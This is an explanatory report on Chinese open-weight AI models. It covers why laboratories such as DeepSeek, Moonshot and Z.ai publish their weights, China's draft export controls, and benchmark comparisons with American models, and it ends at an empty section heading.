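# Chinese open-weight AI models and the question of whether to treat China as an enemy

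## Open-weight models, the Chinese laboratories and the contests called the AI race

Chinese companies publish many of their AI models as files that anyone may download and run. The leading American laboratories, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the files of their strongest models private and sell access to them. This difference took its present form in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup, released its R1 model, which performed close to American products at a fraction of the cost. The difference now affects most disputes over AI between the United States and China, partly because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

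### What a person can do with a downloaded model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose maker posts the weights for download, usually on Hugging Face, a New York platform where developers share models.

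Running an open-weight model takes few steps. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, lists two commands, one to install a server program and one to fetch the model and start it. The user's own machine then answers requests in the same format as OpenAI's paid service, so users don't have to send their questions or documents to an outside company. Revolut, the British financial technology company, had 2,000 engineers program with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

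Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in November 2026, but running it takes the kind of server hardware that companies, universities and governments own. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing each weight to half a byte still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a home graphics card, as ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out. Like most large models now, K3.1 Pro uses a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network (here about 104 billion weights) works on any given piece of text. This saves computation, but the machine still has to store all the weights. By contrast, a 35-billion-weight model at half a byte per weight fits on a good desktop graphics card.

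Researchers with their own copy of a model can also record what happens in the network as it works, and test it with no company filtering the answers. Owners of a copy can change it too, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories this way, and a Singapore programme adapted Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. The Qwen team had counted more than 180,000 such derivatives of its models by January 2026, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026).

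Finally, a company can run the model on its own servers and sell access to it. The licence decides how freely such a company, called a host, may operate. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that the model comes under the MIT License, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any firm that sells K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* adds that very large products must show the model's name in their interface. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review from providers with more than $10 billion in revenue, which affects the big American cloud companies and few others.

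Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reserves "open-source" for models whose makers release the training code and data as well as the weights. With the weights alone, a user can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or inspect its training data. Chinese companies and officials still say "open source", but *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights.

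A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and customers use it through an app or a paid interface. The maker can block a user, add a filter or retire the model. DeepSeek publishes weights but has the same control over its paid service. From 14 September 2026 it sent every request for its V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash instead, as it announced to customers (DeepSeek, 2026). Someone who has downloaded a model can keep the old version indefinitely.

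Compute is processing power, mostly from AI chips, and a laboratory needs it both to train models and to serve users. Developing a model takes much more compute than a single training run. MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, says reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation use 30 to 40 percent of its research and development compute. American export controls have made compute the scarce resource for Chinese laboratories since October 2022 by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

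Models read and write in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and companies use them to measure usage and set prices. Moonshot charges $2 for every million tokens a customer sends to K3.1 Pro and $10 for every million the model writes. People's Daily reports that China's total usage exceeds 500 trillion tokens a day.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely use it to train small models on answers from their own larger ones. Distilling a rival's model is contentious, and Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials have accused several Chinese laboratories of doing so. Moonshot denies the accusation.

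### The five laboratories

DeepSeek is still the Chinese laboratory most outsiders know. The release of its R1 model led to the chipmaker Nvidia suffering the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Investors had assumed that good models required more of Nvidia's chips than DeepSeek seemed to have used. By October 2026 DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to NDTV Profit.

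Unlike the others, Alibaba develops AI as a sideline to a very large online shopping and cloud computing business. It was developing its Qwen models well before R1, and by January 2026 they were the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. Alibaba also designs AI chips through a division called T-Head.

Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models and closed a funding round in October 2026 at a valuation of about $50 billion. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It began in 2019 with technology from Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). MiniMax, which was founded in 2021 and also makes the Hailuo video generator, listed there the same month. ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) reported that MiniMax's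 shares rose by more than 40 percent at one point on 4 December, the day after it launched a new model.

These five laboratories come up most, but there are others. Baidu, the search company, used to keep its models closed but now publishes some of its flagships. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which is best known for phones, led a run of 16 Chinese models in a single month this autumn.

### From R1 to the winter of 2026

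After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories built on Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025), and within months American developers were building on Chinese models. In July 2025 Moonshot published Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* compared it to DeepSeek's breakthrough.

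OpenAI responded on 5 August 2025 by publishing gpt-oss, a pair of models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but they fell well short of the best models it sold. DeepSeek followed with a preview of V4 in April 2026.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. It was the largest open-weight model to that date, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and it set off a debate in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese models. In August, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different models. It handled about 23 trillion tokens in six days while developers argued over whether a Western or a Chinese laboratory had made it. The model was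 Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, and the company published the weights the day it acknowledged making it.

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, on 10 September and an updated version on 17 October. MiniMax published the weights of its 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash on 23 October (TechNode, *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model*, 2026). Moonshot opened paid access to K3.1 Pro the same day and published its weights on 4 November.

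Since then, some Chinese laboratories have withheld or delayed the weights of their newest models. On 16 November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, noted the break with earlier Qwen flagships. In July the company had promised to publish a model of the same size, 2.4 trillion parameters. It will still publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, and released the first, with 35 billion parameters, on 4 December. Z.ai has so far offered its newest flagship, GLM-5.4, only to subscribers. It promises to publish the weights once it has finished hardening the model's security, but has given no date. MiniMax launched M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December and says it plans to publish the weights, as Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model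 for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reported. On the same day DeepSeek issued a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers and sets stricter conditions for the upper two, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

In early December 2026, the newest flagship is unavailable for download at three of the five laboratories. It is unclear how significant this is, since short delays are normal. Moonshot published K3 eleven days after announcing it and K3.1 Pro twelve days after putting it on sale, and Z.ai took about two weeks with GLM-5.3. M4 is only two days old, so its delay may be normal too. Qwen4-Max looks like a real change of policy, since Alibaba has said it will stay closed. Z.ai may or may not release the weights of GLM-5.4. Xataka suspects that the official reason is security and the actual one is subscription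 income, which is plausible, though Z.ai kept its word last time.

### Four contests under one word

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the Race" and declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". There are at least four contests, rather than the single one that "race" suggests, and a country could win one while losing another.

The contest that gets the most attention is over the frontier, the most capable models at a given time. A country would win it if its laboratories had models that could do things no other country's models could, for long enough to matter. When Moonshot published K3, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis placed it third, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

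Another contest is over whose models are most widely used. A country would win it if most of the world's developers, companies and governments built on its models and came to depend on its suppliers and technical standards. The best model won't necessarily win, because a slightly weaker one that is free to download may spread further. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told DW that much depends on how easily developers can build on a product and how much people like using it. The American plan also addressed this contest by calling for the export of the country's "full AI technology stack" to allies.

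Both contests depend on the supply of chips. For the United States, winning the contest over chips would mean keeping a lead in compute that China cannot close. For China, it would mean making enough good chips at home to stop needing American ones. Recent evidence on how near China is to that goal is mixed. DeepSeek now serves customers on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reported DeepSeek's disclosure on 1 December that each chip earns about 37 percent of what an unnamed competing chip earns per hour at the same prices. On 3 December MiniMax announced that M4 on the same Huawei chip delivers three times the output of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. MiniMax compared two different models, so its result mostly measures how efficient M4's design is. DeepSeek's figure is the better guide to the chips themselves, and by that measure the gap is still wide.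 DeepSeek gave no purchase prices or power costs, so its figure does not show which chip is cheaper to use.

The last contest is military and includes intelligence work. One side would win it if AI gave its armed forces and spy agencies an advantage in battle, cyberattack or surveillance that the other could not match. Public models are a poor guide to who is ahead, because a laboratory may post a weaker model on Hugging Face than it could give its government. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and the published model solves 81 percent of the problems in an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. Published weights also reach people outside both sides' armies. According to a Forbes report relayed by NDTV Profit, one Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents running on DeepSeek and Kimi models, and on an older version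 of Anthropic's Claude, against as many as 100 organisations.

Publishing weights is a strange move in the contest for the frontier, because it gives a laboratory's work to its rivals, including American ones, but it makes obvious sense in the contest for use. It does not directly produce more chips, and its military effect is hard to see from outside. One question is how open release affects prices, dependence on foreign suppliers and what governments can still control, when anybody can copy a model near the frontier. The other is whether China is a competitor, which wants the same prize as the United States; an adversary, whose gains may threaten American security but with which limited agreements are possible; or an enemy, whose every gain counts as an American loss.

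## Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights

When a laboratory publishes its weights, any host can offer the model at a price that doesn't have to cover the cost of training. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) estimates that cost at around $200 million for a frontier open-weight model in 2026. The laboratory also shows competitors its design, and it cannot take back the release.

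A paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, gives five explanations for why Chinese laboratories accept these losses. Distillation and efficient designs make Chinese models cheap to train, so giving them away costs less than it appears to. Strong models that anyone can download bring China prestige. They also make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices. Beijing steers large amounts of cheap capital into technology, much of it from household savings that cannot easily leave the country, so firms can absorb losses. Finally, free models raise demand for the cloud services, power equipment and hardware that Chinese companies sell. According to the paper, these reasons reinforce one another, which makes the practice durable.

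Cheap training and cheap capital explain how a laboratory can afford to give a model away, but a firm that can afford this would usually still rather sell the model. The evidence for cheap training is also thin. The cited figure is DeepSeek's disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train, which covers only the reasoning training added to an existing base model. So the laboratories must publish their weights mostly because of what they get in return.

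### Scarce chips

Serving a model takes compute for as long as customers use it. A laboratory with few chips can publish the weights and let foreign hosts, who can buy Nvidia's best hardware, serve the model instead. The laboratory gives up revenue from those customers, but it had too little hardware to earn that revenue itself. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has 5 percent of America's compute.

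Kotasthane and colleagues call this account a myth. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have had spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which had the most chips, published the most models while smaller startups first tried to sell access. Some capacity was idle. Data centres in provinces with subsidised electricity ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

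The comparison between firms no longer holds up well, though. Alibaba has since kept Qwen4-Max closed, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed even though it has large data centres. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both startups, have kept publishing. Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern. It has postponed releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, yet so far it offers GLM-5.4 only to subscribers. Scarce chips are probably one reason some startups publish, but they don't explain what the whole industry does.

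*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between American restrictions and Chinese openness. It counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied public projects in the weeks around four US policy events, from the CHIPS Act of August 2022 to the tighter export rules of December 2024. Copies of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group it associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study used a crude method, time of day, to assign developers to countries, and because copying a project is a different decision from publishing a model.

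Publishing weights can also ease the chip shortage by letting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to a model directly. Liang told the same investors that Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage of CUDA, the software that ties developers to Nvidia's chips, but that it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

### Outside developers, recruits and investors

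Supporters of open release often say that developers around the world improve the models for free. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that outsiders had adapted from them. The best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the official versions on standard tests. Their advantage was largest among models with fewer than 10 billion weights and shrank with model size, so the flagship models gained least.

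After releasing Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing weights does little to improve the company's base model but helps it find customers. He gave the example of a startup that trains a legal assistant on K2 with its own tools. Yang has an incentive to praise the open-source community, so his claim that publishing does little for the base model is somewhat more credible.

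The laboratories learn from each other. DeepSeek built one version of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen, and ByteDance adapted another Qwen model into a video-captioning tool that became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares the laboratories to a study group. This sharing helps explain why Chinese AI as a whole moves quickly. It is a weaker reason for any single laboratory to publish, because a company can read everyone else's releases and keep its own best work private, as ByteDance does.

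Laboratory leaders' statements support a simpler motive: to become known. Liang said in 2024 that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earns respect. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, gave the most specific account in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote. Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024, but the success of R1 convinced the company's leaders that they could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from paid access. Li added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API" (the paid interface). Publishing the weights gets around this distrust because customers can run the model without sending anything to China.

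Fame also helps with hiring and fundraising, although the evidence is mostly individual cases. Luong cites MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong and whose shares doubled on the first day. Investors were also buying into the company's popular video generator, so we can't tell from the listing how much open weights contributed.

### Undercutting rivals and selling the rest

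In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, Yang said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational. He expected laggards to do it, "to stir things up". Lee says something similar about Chinese companies: "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." A laggard that publishes its model loses little revenue, because few people would have paid for it, and makes it harder for the leader to charge for its own. If this explanation is right, laboratories are likely to publish less as they catch up. None of the founders whom Kotasthane and colleagues quote says that the aim is to damage American revenue, so that motive is inferred from market incentives.

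Alibaba has the clearest commercial reason to publish, because it sells the computing power needed to run models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source "will drive demand for AI", including demand for training and running models. In early 2026 he contrasted companies like Alibaba with pure model developers, which struggle to make money from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the quarter to September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers building on free Qwen models, but the figure covers the whole cloud business and doesn't show how much came from those developers.

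Laboratories without a cloud business make money by selling access to their own models, often before releasing the weights. Moonshot's licence also requires large hosts to negotiate terms. Alibaba has adopted both methods. In August, it began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a week before it planned to release the weights, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba also sought a share of other hosts' revenue.

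### The two loops

Luong argues that open models drive two feedback loops, one digital and one industrial. In the digital loop, Chinese laboratories publish models, developers adopt and adapt them, the laboratories build on the results, and the better models attract more developers. Download and adaptation counts support the early steps. Chinese models overtook American ones in total Hugging Face downloads in August 2025, and developers were soon posting adaptations of them at nearly twice the rate for American models. Nobody has comparable data on whether those adaptations improve the next flagship, and Yang's remarks about K2 suggest that they help little.

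In the industrial loop, cheap open models lead factories, logistics firms and robot makers to install AI. Using it generates data that nobody can collect from the web. The data improve the models, which companies then put to more uses. Luong believes that American export controls barely affect this process, because a small model that inspects parts on a production line doesn't need the most advanced chips.

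Most of the evidence for the industrial loop comes from individual factories. At one in Guangdong, AI trained on camera data cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. At the display maker BOE, an AI system spots microscopic defects, draws up a repair plan and coordinates the fix with the machines, according to People's Daily. In both cases a company improved its own tools with its own data. Luong infers the next step, in which factory data improve the models that everybody uses. Chinese manufacturers may gain a good deal from AI even if that step never happens. Open weights may hinder it, since a factory that runs a model on its own servers need not send the laboratory any data. Luong also reports that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data and that Z.ai's cofounder Tang Jie called the country's best data "fragmented and scattered".

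### A central plan or a crowded market

The Chinese government has long favoured open source. Its 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms, its 2021 five-year plan made open source part of national digital strategy, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have also invested millions in open-source AI, and some provinces cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud costs of training a model.

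If these policies had decided what laboratories release, the leading startups would have been publishing the weights of their flagship models well before 2025. Z.ai and Moonshot were still selling closed flagships in 2024, and Li says Z.ai changed its mind after R1 succeeded. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think Beijing saw the political value of a trend it had not started and then encouraged it.

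The market also looks too crowded for a central plan. Chinese companies had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator by early 2026. Tsai said that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's engineers cancelled their holidays and slept on the office floor until they had a competitive model. Firms from elsewhere in the technology industry, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the game studio miHoYo, have started building models too, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. Companies differ over openness, and sometimes disagree internally. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about income from paid access.

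Cheung and Wang describe open weights as part of a national strategy and make a good case that the practice suits Beijing. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off its access. This explains why the government allows and subsidises open release, but the companies still seem to make their own decisions to publish.

### Xi's speech

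Xi Jinping gave the policy its most prominent endorsement on 17 July 2026, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai marking the founding of a new Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the next of his four points, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and towards the end of the speech he asked for better "measures to forestall loss of control".

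Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes this as unconditional encouragement. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, reads it as an unresolved balance between development and security, and the text supports his reading. He also points out that the phrase about open source dates from the 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. Colville, in *AI Under Heaven—01*, notes that Chinese state media used the term in March for the design of AI chips. Xi could therefore restrict frontier models without contradicting himself. Chinese agencies have already been more cautious than Xi. The planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

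### What could end the practice

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that open release is under pressure because bigger models need more revenue and stronger ones are riskier to give away.

Some laboratories have already withheld the weights of models to earn revenue from them. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max and the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its paid interface. It then released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November. Webster thinks business reasons best explain the Qwen 3.6 decision, because Alibaba has the servers to reach customers itself and other cloud services to sell them. Alibaba still gives away smaller Qwen4 models, which can bring developers to its cloud while the flagship earns money directly.

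Some companies have responded to the security risk by weakening the models they publish. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, and Moonshot took a similar approach with K3.1 Pro.

China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai this summer to discuss restricting the most advanced models. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. No Chinese model had reached the training threshold by late October, but Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max,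 K3.1 Pro and M4 exceed the parameter threshold.

The draft export controls have large exceptions for open release. They leave out technology that is already public, and the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. These licences are not yet available, but a duty to register before licensing weights abroad took effect at once, as *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, points out. A commentary account affiliated with state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the draft has not stopped large releases. But it gives companies a new reason to stay closed, because selling access to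 the same model through an app or paid interface would need no licence.

Kotasthane and colleagues expected graduated restrictions around late 2028. They argued that Beijing would wait until the market had shrunk to a few large firms, foreign developers depended on Chinese cloud services, and other countries' open models were holding down American prices anyway. If it acted earlier, they reasoned, developers would switch to other suppliers' models. The October draft resembles one of their scenarios, a licence for models above a certain size, but it came two years earlier than they expected, and the promised automatic licences make it much milder. The ministry's consultation closed on 15 November, and the rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

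Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will push Beijing further, since it already watches the domestic internet closely. He considers a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon made with AI a more likely trigger. Chinese officials may also feel they have time, because American laboratories are ahead and will probably run into new dangers first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release.

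## How close the Chinese models are and what that rests on

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score that Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes. The top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. By 27 November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware. American laboratories pulled further ahead in those months, but the gaps of 3 and 18 points are not on the same scale because Artificial Analysis also changed its tests.

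### Combined scores

Artificial Analysis builds the index from nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one test a model produces documents for simulated business projects, and in another it changes the code of open-source programs. The company drops tests the best models have nearly mastered and adds harder ones. In September it also put more weight on questions it keeps private, saying this would prevent gaming.

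Each revision of the index changes its scale. On 30 April Kimi K2.6 scored 54, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July the same model scored 44. So K3.1 Pro's score of 47 doesn't mean it is weaker than K3, which scored 57 on an older version. Harder tests also tend to widen the gaps between models' scores, so an 18-point lead in November may reflect a smaller difference in ability than the same lead would have in July.

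The overall gap also depends on how the index weights its tests. In Moonshot's own results, which ITHome reproduced, K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work (65.7 percent against 66.4) and beats it at automating office software (73.3 against 69.5). On a test of scientific computing, K3.1 Pro scores 38.1 and Opus 5.5 scores 63.3. That test counts for 15 percent of the index, so the 25-point difference lowers K3.1 Pro's overall score by almost 4 points relative to Opus 5.5. A research institute would find this gap large, but a company automating its invoices would hardly notice it.

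Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about 8 points behind the best closed ones.

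Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's estimate of 2.7 percent in April, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, "the lowest on record". These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so a small one can represent a large gap. On Epoch's scale, K2.6 is about 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference equal to more than six months of progress.

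### Turning points into months

Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a 7-point gap is about six months.

The same calculation would put this year's average gap of 8 points at nearly seven months, but Epoch counts it as four. Such figures disagree partly because capability rises in jumps as laboratories release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three ways to deal with this: counting back to the frontier model that scored just below the Chinese one, counting back to the one that scored just above it, or comparing smooth trend lines.

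Epoch's scores for K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026, show how much its estimated lag depends on which model it is compared with. K2.6 scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150), which came out more than eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five months earlier. On the trend line, K2.6 was about five months behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader when K2.6 came out. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which put K2.6 more than six months behind. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the usual rate.

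For these reasons "about half a year" is as precise as such an estimate can reasonably be. Tom's Hardware reports two newer estimates. Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and in September Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models in general. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could now reach nine months, but that is a forecast, partly about the effect of new American restrictions, and not a measurement.

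### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluates Chinese and American models itself. It downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own servers. For closed American models, it switches off the outer safety filters so that refusals don't lower their scores. Its results therefore compare what the models can do, which is sometimes more than the public can get from them.

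CAISI scores models using item response theory rather than by averaging their test results. This method, taken from standardised exams, estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The odds that a model solves a task are 10 raised to the power of (ability minus difficulty) / 400, so a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds. In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, according to the Russian site Takoe Kino. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

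CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and showed the gap widening. The Decoder objected in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed fairly steady, and it suspected CAISI of a political agenda. Other critics pointed out that DeepSeek did worst on the two of CAISI's nine tests that were not public. CAISI says it chose its tests in advance, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026).

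CAISI's next result was better for the Chinese side. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. In cybersecurity it matches Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. The results vary a great deal by test:

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
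| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

*Scores in percent, from CAISI.*

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench, CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. One explanation is that laboratories tune their models to public tests, or that test questions leak into the training data, and a private test removes both advantages. The table also supports a simpler explanation, that the tests differ in difficulty. Models score close to the maximum on the school mathematics and science tests, so those tests can't separate strong models, whoever made them. ExploitBench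 is public and hard, and GLM-5.2 trails badly there too. Difficulty probably explains a good part of what critics and CAISI both attribute to the tests being private.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that recent open models match, in cybersecurity, closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these models, but the estimate is AISI's own.

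The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got through 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target, while the best American models did in about 20 of 41 cases. The institutes call these results preliminary because they ran few tests. By November K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own table, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100.

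### User rankings

The website Arena ranks models by what people prefer. In its older rankings, users see two answers without knowing which models wrote them and pick the better one. K3 looked strongest in these rankings. It came first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in July, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

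The newer Agent Arena ranks models on real working sessions instead of votes. It counts signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands, and estimates how far each model is above or below average. ITHome reported that in early November K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. It scored 5.1 percent above average, compared with 0.9 percent for K3.

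User rankings are harder to game with leaked questions, and they reflect things people care about. But they also reward what users can easily judge. People can tell at a glance whether a web page looks good, but few could say whether a proof or a piece of security code is sound. K3 led the front-end ranking but did not reach the most serious outcome in any of ExploitBench's 41 cases.

Ranks can also exaggerate a change. K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But the newer models above it came from only four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

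### What public scores leave out

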